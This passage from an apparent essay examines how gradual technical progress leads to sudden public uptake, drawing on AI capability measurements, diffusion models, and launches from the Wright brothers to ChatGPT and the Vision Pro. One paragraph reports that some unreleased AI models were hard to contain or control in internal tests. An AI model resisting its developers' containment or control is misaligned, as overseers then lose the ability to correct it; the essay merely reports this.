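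The newest horizon estimates are the least certain. In the January 2026 version of the test, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that any result above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, which helps, but changing the tasks can also change the measured growth rate.

Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, hiding the later results to see which curve predicted them best. For three measures, a pair of straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The change began in 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which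 a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that did show it focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can train on the results. Epoch warns that other skills may not have improved at the same rate.

ChatGPT's launch led to an enormous increase in AI use without visibly changing the trend in capabilities. Reasoning models did change that trend, but for almost a year few ChatGPT users chose them. Someone looking only at user numbers would have mistaken ChatGPT's launch for the technical turning point.

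Progress may have sped up again since then. In 2026, METR examined how much AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic. Its main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research work. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

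The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows less sign of a second acceleration among public models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, a rise of about 17 points a year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about 13 months after GPT-5, a rise of about 15 points a year. Two intervals are weak evidence, and the earlier one includes the one-off gain from reasoning models. But Astra was only two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which is less than two months of progress at that pace, and the index shows no jump to match the excitement that autumn.

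Costs fell throughout. Epoch's 13-fold yearly decline means the price of a given level of performance halves about every three and a quarter months. Some prices fell much faster. The price of reaching 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent. Epoch's figure is an average, so it cannot show whether the decline sped up at any particular release.

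### Models the public has not seen

Nearly all of these measures cover public models, and companies have often had better unreleased ones. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT with an older model, and released GPT-4 the following March. This helps explain why ChatGPT underwhelmed the people who made it. Google had described a capable chatbot, Meena, in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in 2021, but before ChatGPT launched, the public could try LaMDA only in a few limited demonstrations.

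The gap between internal and public models now seems large. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies doubt their strongest models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back.

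Delays like these can turn steady progress into a visible jump. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a company releases nothing for nine months, its next public model would have a horizon 5.7 times as long as the last one's, for example forty hours instead of seven. This would be a discontinuity of zero by the AI Impacts formula, but the public would still have to adjust to nine months of progress at once. The Wrights created a similar jump by keeping their machine out of sight until 1908.

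Competition limits how long a company can delay a release, because a rival may release something similar first. It limits the delay less if the leading companies all hold back for the same reason. An unreleased model can also affect people outside the company. Mathematicians could not query the model that wrote the October manuscripts, because it was unreleased, but they learned what it could do from 722 papers.

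## Why can steady improvement lead to sudden uptake?

Wilbur Wright's aeroplane of 1908, Mosaic and ChatGPT were all modest improvements on what came before them, but the public responded suddenly. Economists, marketing researchers and historians of technology have described several ways in which small improvements to a technology can produce a large jump in its use or reputation. Five of these apply to the famous launches. They can work together, and most of the launches show signs of more than one.

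### A threshold on a single attribute

A technology usually has to be good enough in several respects before anyone can use it for a given purpose. When it falls short in only one, a small improvement there makes years of progress in the others useful at once.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is the clearest example. Ships had been getting steadily faster. The steamship *Great Western* crossed in 15.5 days in 1838 and the *Mauretania* in 4.5 days in 1907, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Liner Transatlantic Crossing Times, 1833*. Grace notes that the Wrights' 1903 machine, with a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, could match the record average speed of a liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have crossed at that speed about six years before the ships did, too small a lead to count as a substantial discontinuity. But a crossing is about 1,600 miles, and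 the machine had flown only 260 metres.

Aircraft became much faster over the next fifteen years, which made no difference to the Atlantic record because none of them could fly far enough. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across in about 16 hours, around four times as fast as the record-holding liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the jump at more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. The arithmetic behind it is simple:

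crossing record = highest speed among all craft with a range of at least 1,600 miles

The record can jump even when aircraft speed and range both improve smoothly, because fast aircraft can't compete until they have enough range. Each additional year they can't compete makes the jump larger.

The record measures capability, though. AI Impacts counts any craft that carried a person across or could have done so, and one crossing is enough. Passengers waited much longer, because they wanted a reasonable fare, a warm cabin and a very safe flight as well as range. The limits of 1920s aircraft made commercial flights prohibitive, according to *The Beginnings of Commercial Transatlantic Services*. Lickorish and Kershaw (1953), in *Rivalry between sea and air on the North Atlantic*, wrote that no regular passenger service by air linked Europe and North America before the Second World War, although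 they must have left out the airship *Hindenburg* and the flying boats that started in the summer of 1939. Air traffic doubled between 1948 and 1952 and again by 1957, according to EBSCO's *Boeing 707 Begins Commercial Service*. That year, 38 years after Alcock and Brown's flight, more people flew over the Atlantic than sailed across it for the first time.

Crossing a single threshold therefore causes sudden uptake only if it is the last one blocking ordinary users. Of the four launches, ChatGPT fits this description best. Once OpenAI had made a fluent model easy for beginners to use, the public got several years of progress in AI writing and programming at once. Mosaic is similar, but the attribute that had lagged behind was ease of installation.

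If this explanation is right, the launched product should look ordinary on the measures experts follow and unusual on one they had neglected. OpenAI's staff did see ChatGPT that way. The explanation's weakness is that anyone can pick out a missing attribute after a product has succeeded. ChatGPT's case has at least some independent support, because earlier systems that lacked either quality or convenience never became popular.

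### Users with similar standards

Suppose each person adopts the technology as soon as its quality meets their minimum standard. Suppose also that quality rises by 5 points a year, from 90 to 110, and that people's standards follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 100. How suddenly people adopt the technology then depends on the standard deviation, which measures how much their standards differ.

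| Year | Quality | Uptake with similar standards (standard deviation 5) | Uptake with varied standards (standard deviation 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 2% | 31% |
| 1 | 95 | 16% | 40% |
| 2 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 105 | 84% | 60% |
| 4 | 110 | 98% | 69% |

Each figure is the share of people whose standard is no higher than the current quality:

uptake = Φ((quality − 100) ÷ standard deviation)

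Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. The technology improves at the same pace in both columns. When people's standards are similar, almost everyone adopts within four years. When they vary, uptake climbs by 9 or 10 points a year. A year before the table begins, with quality at 85, uptake in the group with similar standards would have been about 0.1 percent, so hardly anyone would have noticed the technology. Two years later, one person in six in that group would have been using it.

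At its steepest, uptake rises each year by about 0.4 × the yearly improvement ÷ the standard deviation of people's standards. That is about 40 percentage points if the yearly improvement equals the standard deviation, and 10 if it is a quarter as large. Doubling the pace of improvement has the same effect on the curve as halving the spread of people's standards, so it is impossible to tell from the curve alone whether fast improvement or similar standards made it steep.

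Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* traces this idea to a 1969 paper by the economist Paul David, which became famous despite long remaining unpublished. In theories of this kind, uptake is fastest when the technology reaches the level at which the largest number of potential users become willing to adopt it.

We rarely know how similar people's standards are. They should be similar when most people do the same kind of work or compare the technology with the same alternative, and vary widely when it has many uses. Standards for electronic components seem to vary widely. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, analysed about 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues. For each of the 29 capabilities they examined in detail, they calculated the share of records that reached at least three quarters of the frontier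 (a level near the best on offer). The median share was 1.46 percent. Manufacturers evidently still offer parts far below the frontier, presumably because many customers have no use for better ones or will not pay for them. But these figures count a part that nobody orders the same as a bestseller, so they do not show what people buy.

Smartphones offer a rough test, since falling prices brought them within more people's budgets. Their share of phone sales rose from 10 percent in 2007 to 14 percent in 2009 and 54 percent in 2013. If budgets followed a bell curve, smartphones moved along it by about 0.1 standard deviations a year until 2009 and about 0.3 a year from then until 2013. Steady improvement could therefore explain the growth after 2010, when smartphones were reaching the middle of the curve, where budgets are most concentrated. It cannot explain why the pace roughly tripled in 2010,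 as cheap Android phones spread and the economy recovered. The shares come from different research firms and describe sales rather than owners, so the exact values are unreliable, but measurement differences are unlikely to explain such a large change.

### A move to a new use

Biologists use the term *punctuated equilibrium* for a pattern in which species barely change for long periods and new ones appear comparatively quickly. *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (Levinthal, 1998) applies this idea to technology. Its critical event is speciation, in which people apply an existing technology to a new purpose. The technology may hardly change at that moment, but its new users judge it by different criteria and may have much more money to spend, so it begins to develop in a different direction. It may eventually spread to further uses and replace older technologies.

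Levinthal's main example is wireless communication. The dates below come from Maclauren's timeline in *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*. In 1887 Heinrich Hertz transmitted and detected wireless signals in a laboratory, where the equipment only had to show that the waves existed. In 1896 Guglielmo Marconi received a message over two miles. He used the same kind of spark transmitter as Hertz, but for telegraphy, so range became the main thing to improve.

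Speech required different equipment. A spark produces separate bursts, which are good enough for Morse code, but a voice needs a continuous wave to carry it. Lee de Forest applied for a patent in 1907 on the triode, a vacuum tube that could amplify weak signals. In 1915 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company sent speech from Arlington, Virginia, to the Eiffel Tower. Regular broadcasts for people with vacuum-tube sets began in 1920. Radio was new to these listeners, but engineers had been working on it for 33 years. Anyone with a receiver could hear a wireless message, which had been a drawback for private conversation but was an advantage for broadcasting. Customers now wanted a cheap set with decent sound, and small sets opened another market in 1933.

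In 2002 Levinthal and Ron Adner, another management scholar, restated the theory for managers. They argued that discontinuities generally do not come from a single event in a technology's development. Nuclear weapons are an exception. According to Grace, explosives took about a thousand years to go from about half as effective as the same amount of TNT to about twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. Armies had wanted stronger explosives all along, and this leap came from nuclear fission, which scientists had only recently discovered.

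The iPhone fits the theory well. Before 2007, multi-touch was mainly in laboratories and a few computer accessories, such as the FingerWorks pads, where it competed with the mouse and keyboard that most people found adequate. On a phone it replaced a cramped set of keys, and Apple could spend far more on it than FingerWorks could. The theory predicts that the technology will then change direction, and phone design did so within about two years, well before the growth in sales.

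Mosaic and ChatGPT also took a technology from specialists to the general public. But nearly every successful launch finds new users, so the theory's fit with so many cases is a reason for caution. Testing the theory requires deciding in advance what counts as a new use, then checking whether the new users wanted something different from the old ones.

### Imitation and network effects

People also copy one another, which can speed up uptake even if the technology stays exactly the same. The standard model comes from Frank Bass, who tested it on eleven consumer durables in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969):

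dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual buyers who have already bought the product, t is the time in years since its launch, and dF/dt is how fast F is growing. The share still to buy is 1 − F. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which these people would buy without the influence of earlier buyers, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. Earlier buyers' influence is qF, which grows in proportion to F, and the constant q is called the coefficient of imitation.

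Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, combined 213 applications of such models from 15 articles. The averages were p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With these values, 3 percent of the eventual market buys per year at the start. Multiplying out the right-hand side gives p + (q − p)F − qF², which is largest when F = (q − p) ÷ 2q, or 0.46. Solving the equation for the time at which this happens gives

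t* = ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q) = ln(12.7) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

At that point the market is buying at a rate of 11 percent a year, nearly four times the initial rate.

This growth is faster, but hardly sudden. While few people have bought the product, imitation alone doubles their number every ln 2 ÷ q years, or about 1.8 years at the average q. The number of web servers went from doubling every five months to doubling every 2.8 months. If imitation caused all of that growth, q must have risen from about 1.7 to 3, or from roughly four to eight times the average. Such values are plausible for free software, since adopting what a friend uses costs nothing and takes less than an evening.

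A launch can affect this process in two ways. Publicity temporarily raises p, which brings in new users but leaves q unchanged. Making the product easier to try after a friend recommends it raises q, so growth stays faster after the publicity fades. Mosaic's launch probably raised both p and q.

Products that took longer to start selling also tended to take longer to reach peak sales, which is evidence against the idea that a long quiet period leads to sudden uptake. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied 32 consumer durables in the United States. They measured the time from the last patent before launch to the first substantial sales, which averaged 8.3 years and ranged from zero for the electric knife to 23 years for the dishwasher. The correlation between this time and the time sales then took to peak was 0.68. The dishwasher,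 which took another 49 years to peak, strongly influences that result, and without it the figures in their table give a correlation of 0.54.

Their explanation is that whatever first holds a product back, such as a high price or complexity, usually persists. Some potential customers also wait because they expect the product to get better and cheaper. The sample includes only household goods that people have to pay for and that eventually succeeded. It may therefore be of little use for understanding free software, but it is evidence against the idea that slow development by itself makes uptake sudden.

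*Network effects* can produce much more abrupt changes than ordinary imitation. A technology has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it, as a telephone does. Suppose ten colleagues are considering a new messaging program. One is willing to use it alone, another needs to see one other user first, another needs to see two, and so on up to nine. They all adopt it, one after another. But if the colleague who needed to see one other user needed to see two instead, the first person would remain the only user, even though nine of the ten were as willing as before.

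The example follows a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. Young (2016), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, shows that for any mixture of such requirements, uptake stops at the first level where the share of people willing to join is no larger than the share who have already joined. In one of Young's examples, it stops at 50 percent. A small improvement that persuades a few people whose requirements are just above the stopping point can therefore set off a long chain of further adoptions.

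Cabral combines network effects with differences between users and a cost that falls over time. Each user's benefit is

benefit = θ((1 − λ) + λn)

where θ is how much the person values the technology, n is the share of people using it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much of the benefit depends on other users. If λ is small, uptake rises smoothly as the cost falls. Above a critical value of λ, uptake jumps from a low level to a high one after a tiny fall in cost. The same happens if λ is fixed and people's values of θ are close enough together, so similar users and network effects reinforce each other. In practice people need time to notice that others have joined, which stretches the jump into a steep S-shaped curve.

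Often a new technology also has to displace an old one. Christoph Loch and Bernardo Huberman modelled this in *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion* (1999). In their model, both technologies improve in small steps and become more useful as more people use them. People repeatedly choose between them without knowing exactly how well each performs. The model has two stable states, one in which nearly everyone uses the old technology and one in which nearly everyone uses the new one, and the switch between them is rapid.

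A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how steady improvement can lead to sudden uptake. Suppose a technology's value to each user is its quality plus a bonus of up to 20 points, in proportion to the share of people using it. Everyone uses the old technology, whose quality starts at 100 and rises by 1 point a year. The new one starts at 90 and rises by 5 points a year, so its quality overtakes the old one's after two and a half years. But anyone who switches alone gives up the 20-point bonus, so switching becomes worthwhile only after seven and a half years. For the five years in between, the new technology is better but has no users. After that, each person who switches makes the new technology more attractive and the old one less so, and the rest soon follow.

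In Loch and Huberman's full model, people may switch before the new technology is as good as the old one if their resistance to switching is low, or long after it has surpassed the old one if their resistance is high. A better technology may also never spread widely. The date of a mass switch is therefore poor evidence of when the new technology became better.

Mosaic is the clearest case of a network effect among the four launches, since readers attracted publishers and publishers attracted readers. The web's victory over Gopher fits Loch and Huberman's model less well, because Mosaic could open both web and Gopher documents, so nobody had to choose. Phone operating systems fit the model better. Sales of the older ones were still growing in 2010 but fell in 2011, as buyers and app developers moved to Google's and Apple's. ChatGPT had weaker network effects. People copied one another in using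 it, but one person signing up didn't noticeably improve the answers anyone else got.

### Concealment followed by proof

Opinion can also change suddenly because someone has held back the evidence. The closest theory is social learning, which *The Spread of Innovations through Social Learning* (Young, 2005) contrasts with simple word of mouth. In social learning, people adopt a technology once earlier users' experience makes its advantages look large enough to overcome their prior beliefs, rather than as soon as they hear of it. If they can't see that experience, they have no reason to change their minds, however good the technology has become.

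Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a French expert puts the odds that the Wrights have a practical aeroplane at 1 to 99, and that each successful demonstration is independent evidence, three times as likely if they have one as if they don't. Each demonstration then triples the odds. With one demonstration a year, the expert's confidence would rise from 1 percent to 3, 8, 21, 45 and 71 percent over five years. With all five in a single week, it would rise from 1 to 71 percent by the end of the week.

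Secrecy can also lower people's confidence in an invention before they see it. Inventors with a working aeroplane would normally want to show it, so each year without a demonstration made the Wrights look more like bluffers and made the eventual change of opinion larger.

Concealment explains the French experts' reaction at Le Mans better than the other mechanisms do, because their opinion changed far more than the Wrights' airplane had. It does not explain the surge in aeronautical patents, which began before Wilbur Wright flew there. OpenAI produced a similar effect on a shorter timescale by holding mathematical results for a joint release in October 2026. DeepSeek's fame in January 2025 did not come from concealment, because the company had already published its training costs.

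### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Most of these mechanisms can produce an S-shaped curve, so a chart of user numbers is not enough to identify which one was responsible. It is also worth checking that the technology was improving steadily, since a sudden gain in capability would explain the uptake without them.

Improvement is often less steady than it looks. M'Hamdi and Jeong defined a substantial advance in a component as a gain of at least about 26 percent between consecutive measurements, usually a year apart. Most periods of substantial advance (77.8 percent) lasted only one year. In three-year windows that began with such an advance, the first year accounted for 79.3 percent of the total gain on average, compared with a third if growth had been even. Starting each window with a large gain exaggerates this unevenness, since an exceptional year is usually followed by an ordinary one.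 A product with many components can still improve fairly smoothly if their bursts of improvement come at different times.

If capability did not jump, how much each person uses the technology can help show why uptake was sudden. Cabral compares two kinds of theory. In the first, people differ in how much they value the technology, and those who value it most adopt first. In the second, which Cabral calls epidemic, people adopt when they happen to hear about the technology, so the early users are a random sample. The table shows how average use per person changes in each case when network effects are strong enough to provide the technology's whole benefit.

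| Who adopts first | Without network effects | With network effects |
|---|---|---|
| The keenest people | Falls, as less keen people join | Rises, then falls |
| Whoever hears about it first | Stays the same | Rises, as there are more people to contact |

Cabral applies the test to fax machines in the United States. Their number rose sharply around 1987, and the number of pages per machine rose and then fell. This fits strong network effects with the keenest people adopting first. But Cabral admits that the fall has another possible explanation. Cheaper machines may have meant fewer people sharing each one, in which case pages per person could have kept rising.

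The shape of an adoption curve gives some evidence of why people adopted, if the final number of users is known. Young proves that when people adopt simply through contact with users or advertisements, growth cannot speed up after half of the eventual users have adopted, however much they differ. When people wait until enough others have adopted, or until they have seen enough evidence, growth can keep speeding up well past that point. If everyone already knows about the technology and just takes time to act, growth is fastest at the start and then slows. These results assume that people meet at random in a large population, and the test is hard to apply to a new technology because its final number of users becomes clear only years later.

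Showing that concealment explains a sudden uptake requires a different kind of evidence. If the inventors' records show that the capability existed long before the launch, and that people with access to it were not surprised, then outsiders' beliefs changed more than the technology did. Such records exist for the Wright brothers.

### Which jumps could an observer have predicted?

Sudden uptake is easiest to predict when it depends on a single attribute reaching a threshold, because an observer can track both the attribute and the level it has to reach. Grace gives the example of intercontinental missiles. A ballistic missile flies most of its course without power, so its range depends on its speed. To cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, it must travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have worked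 out that the first missile with enough range would far exceed the speed record. The first successful test of such a missile, in August 1957, cut the shortest time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

Predicting the date is harder. In October 1910 the distance record stood at 465 kilometres, having doubled about every seven and a half months since the Wrights' flights of December 1903. At that pace, the range would have reached 1,600 miles by the spring of 1912, seven years before it did. Progress slowed as flights got longer, and the war then put a newspaper's prize for the crossing on hold. Market data may not help much. M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to forecast technical advances in 204 capabilities from their past progress, and adding twenty indicators of the products on sale and the competition between manufacturers did not improve the forecasts.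 The indicators did not include prices or quantities sold, which might have worked better.

When users have similar standards, an observer can estimate the coming rise by asking a sample of people what they would need, or by using early user numbers. Suppose a technology has a million potential users, of whom 23,000 have adopted it by one year and 159,000 by the next. If users' standards follow a bell curve, steady improvement would bring the total to about 500,000 a year later and 840,000 the year after. If there are two million potential users instead, the forecasts become about 590,000 and 1.25 million. The forecast for the first year is fairly safe, but the one for the second depends on a guess about the size of the market.

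Imitation is hard to forecast. The Bass model describes past sales well, but Kohli and colleagues call it fairly unreliable until several years of sales data are available, and by then the rise may be well under way. Their forecasts improved when they added a product's incubation time. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examined twelve innovations and found that a common way of estimating the model's innovation rate (p), imitation rate (q) and market size gives biased results, which shift systematically as more data come in. Strong network effects make timing even harder to predict, because an observer may see that a better technology exists without knowing which small change will start the switch from the established one.

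Sudden uptake is probably hardest to foresee when it comes from a new use, because someone first has to think of that use. When it comes from revealing a technology that was kept secret, people who know the secret can easily foresee it, and sometimes others can too. Several hundred people watched the Wrights fly near Dayton in 1905, so a French expert could have written to a few of them and had good evidence of the flights almost three years before the Wrights flew at Le Mans.

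## How often does a launch have this effect?

Famous launches cannot show how often a launch makes a technology popular, because they became famous by succeeding. Suppose companies hold a thousand well-publicised launches and 50 of them attract many new users. Someone who asks for examples a few years later will hear about a handful of those 50. The examples would look the same if 500 of the launches had succeeded.

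This selection also makes it hard to learn from the famous cases what causes success. Mosaic, the iPhone and ChatGPT all built on years of little-noticed work, but so did plenty of failed products. Such a history predicts success only if it is more common among successes than among failures, and lists of famous launches can't be used to check this because they leave out the failures.

Published failure rates don't show how often a launch suddenly popularizes a gradually developed technology, because many of the products counted are ordinary groceries and a product can stay on the shelves for years without ever selling quickly. The rates also vary widely. Robinson and Veresiu (2025), in *How to Time Your Product Launch for Maximum Success*, write that companies launch over 30,000 new products a year and that 95 percent fail. Oregon State University's *85 Percent of New Food Products Fail*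 traces the 85 percent figure to the research firm Nielsen, which found that only about 15 percent of new packaged goods in the United States were still on sale two years later. Castellion and Markham, in *Perspective*, call any rate of 80 percent or more a myth and cite studies since 1977 that found 40 percent or less.

### Launches that drew crowds but few customers

The table shows five launches that received a great deal of publicity and did not lead to rapid uptake.

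| Launch | Early uptake | What was missing | Later success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Engelbart's demonstration of the mouse and clickable links, December 1968 | A few research laboratories | Computers cheap enough for one person | Personal computers of the 1980s and 1990s |
| AT&T's Picturephone, July 1970 | Fewer than 500 sets in use at its peak | Other people to call; a price well below $160 a month | Video calls over the internet |
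| Apple's Newton, a handheld computer, August 1993 | About 50,000 sold in three months | Reliable handwriting recognition; a smaller case | PalmPilot, 1996 |
| Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle, December 2001 | About 6,000 sold by September 2003 | A price well below $5,000; a suitable place to ride | Partly, in hoverboards and electric scooters |
| Apple's Vision Pro, a headset that mixes digital images with the real world, February 2024 | 390,000 shipped in 2024 | A price well below $3,499; more apps | None yet for Apple; Meta's cheaper headsets did better |

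Both people on a Picturephone video call needed the device, so the first customers had almost nobody to call. AT&T had been demonstrating it to the public since the 1964 New York World's Fair, but publicity could not overcome this network effect. Video calls did not become routine for most office workers until the lockdowns of 2020, half a century after the service began.

The Newton and the Segway were both more ambitious than the products that later succeeded. Apple designed the Newton to read ordinary handwriting, but it often made mistakes. Palm asked customers to learn a simplified alphabet, which was much easier for software to read, and sold about a million devices in 18 months. Dean Kamen, the Segway's inventor, had expected the factory to be making 10,000 machines a week by the end of 2002. Electric scooters later met the need for short city trips more cheaply and left the balancing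 to the rider.

The Vision Pro's sales are hard to interpret. The 390,000 figure comes from IDC, and Slashdot's *IDC Estimates Apple Shipped Just 45,000 Vision Pros Last Quarter* adds that Apple's manufacturer halted production at the start of 2025. But Apple may have sold about as many headsets as it could make, since Fortune (2023) reported before the launch that it was preparing to make fewer than 400,000 in 2024. iDrop News' *Is Apple Giving Up on the Vision Pro?* suggests that production stopped because Apple had built all the units it intended to sell, and notes that production restarted in late 2025.

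Later events are better evidence of weak demand. IDC expected Apple to ship only 45,000 headsets in the last quarter of 2025, even with Christmas and an improved model. By September 2026 Apple had reportedly scrapped four designs for a successor, and a fifth was on "life support", according to Quintet (2026) in *Apple’s Next Vision Headset on ‘Life Support,’ Says Report*. Miller (2026), in *Why Apple Vision Pro never took off like Meta's VR headsets*, blames the price and the lack of an ecosystem, and TechCentral.ie's *Apple scales back marketing and production of Vision Pro* (2026) also blames the design. Apple's fame and marketing evidently don't guarantee a repeat of the iPhone, which sold 3.7 million units in its first six months.

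The table probably exaggerates how often failed technologies return, because people remember a failed launch mainly if a famous company was behind it or if the idea later came back. In another pair of launches, Google Glass failed and the Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses did much better, a difference Robinson and Veresiu attribute partly to timing. That explanation is useful to a company only if it can predict when buyers will be ready, and marketing researchers have studied whether this is possible.

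### How long successful products take to catch on

*Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997), the first systematic study of sales takeoffs, examined 31 kinds of household durables. It defined a takeoff as the first year in which a product's sales growth crosses a threshold. The threshold is higher for products with low sales, because sales of a thousand units a year can easily double by chance, unlike sales of a million.

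Sales rose by over 400 percent on average at takeoff. The 16 products introduced after the Second World War took an average of six years to take off. By then the price had fallen to 63 percent of its original level, but only 1.7 percent of the market had bought one. Many products took off when their price was near $1,000, $500 or $100. The managers Golder and Tellis interviewed mostly expected sales to grow in a straight line, and many did not know that successful products usually had a takeoff.

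A second study, *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007), covered a broader set of 30 innovations, including industrial products such as turbojet engines. The table uses dates from that study to show how long some of them took.

| Product | First sold in the United States | Sales takeoff | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 1890 | 1909 | 19 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 1911 | 1934 | 23 |
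| Electric blanket | 1915 | 1952 | 37 |
| Radio | 1919 | 1923 | 4 |
| Home microwave oven | 1970 | 1976 | 6 |
| Personal computer | 1974 | 1982 | 8 |
| Compact disc player | 1983 | 1985 | 2 |
| Cellular telephone | 1983 | 1986 | 3 |

Across all 30, the delay averages about 14 years and the median is 10, so the launch of the first product of its kind is a poor guide to when people will start buying in large numbers. If the delay were ten years, someone who knew that a new kind of product would eventually succeed, and predicted every year that that year's launches would set off the rise, would be right about one time in ten. Someone who didn't know the product would succeed would be right less often.

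A launch can still matter after smaller companies have created the market. In 1982, the year after IBM entered the personal computer market, sales of personal computers rose 291 percent to over 3 million. IBM's launch was probably only part of the cause, since prices had been falling by about 20 percent a year and the number of manufacturers had been growing since the 1970s.

Researchers disagree about what makes sales take off. Golder and Tellis found that price and the share of people who already owned the product were closely related to when sales took off. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) found that the arrival of new firms explained the timing better than any other factor it tested. In all 30 markets, the number of competitors rose before sales did, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*.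 Agarwal and Bayus think that new firms help mainly by improving primitive early products. Turbojet sales, for example, rose even as prices went up.

The order of events doesn't prove that the new firms caused the takeoffs, because companies may enter a market when they expect demand to rise. Bayus and colleagues also found that new competitors pushed prices down, but that rapidly falling prices discouraged further companies from entering. They conclude that steep early price cuts may delay a takeoff, the opposite of what Golder and Tellis's results suggest. Thirty markets are too few to settle the question, particularly since they range from sewing machines to antibiotics.

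How soon a product takes off also depends on the country. In 2003 Gerard Tellis, Stefan Stremersch and Eden Yin studied ten kinds of consumer durables in 16 European countries and again found an average delay of six years. The delay was almost half as long in Scandinavia as around the Mediterranean, and entertainment products took off about four times as fast as kitchen and laundry appliances. Culture explained some of the differences between countries, while wealth and other economic factors explained little. Chandrasekaran and Tellis (2008), in *Global Takeoff of New Products*, extended the research to 16 products and 31 countries, including developing ones, and found that wealth did matter. The results probably differ because incomes vary much more across the world than within Europe. In the larger study, products took off fastest in Japan and Norway.

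Chandrasekaran and Tellis also found that the delay is getting shorter. The older studies show the same trend. In Golder and Tellis's sample, products introduced before the Second World War took 18 years on average, three times as long as later ones. In the list of 30, the 15 oldest averaged about 19 years and the 15 newest about nine.

Some of this shortening may be an illusion, because a study published in 2002 could not include recent products that succeeded only later. More than half of the 15 oldest products took longer than 16 years to take off, so if products from the 1980s had been just as slow, the study would have missed many of them. This bias probably does not explain the whole trend, since it matters less for products from the 1940s and 1950s, several of which also took off quickly.

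These delays are all for products that eventually succeeded. Bayus and colleagues point out that in 1925, 14 years after the vacuum cleaner went on sale, anyone compiling their list would have classed it as a failure. The research shows that a sudden rise in sales is normal for a successful new product, but it cannot show what share of new products succeed.

### How often capabilities jump

The AI Impacts survey of historical trends measured jumps in what technologies can do, regardless of how many people bought them. Researchers collected suggested examples of sudden progress and found figures for 38 related measures (Grace's introduction gives 37). Ten events clearly equaled more than a century of earlier progress, and five clearly equaled between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 appeared to equal at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too short, noisy or irregular to be sure.

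Twelve of the 38 measures, or 32 percent, had at least one clear jump of more than a century. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are in similar technologies, because the researchers looked for measures that seemed likely to contain one. The bound is also loose because they checked some measures over only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection by starting from a list of 50 technologies in Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about sudden jumps. Sempere read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24 percent, had jumps that seemed big. Sempere guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave four in 50, or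 8 percent.

A small overlap between the two projects supports an estimate of about that size. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible cases of a big jump, and it confirmed three. If the same share of Sempere's 12 were real, about five technologies in 50 would have had a large, clear jump at some point in their history. But seven is a tiny sample, and Sempere based his judgements mostly on encyclopedia articles. The list also has a selection problem, since Wikipedia's editors are more likely to include a technology that became important.

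Several of the largest jumps in the AI Impacts survey had little to do with demand. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss until its owners sold it in 1864. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles high, compared with a previous record of around one mile. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and needed frequent new barrels.

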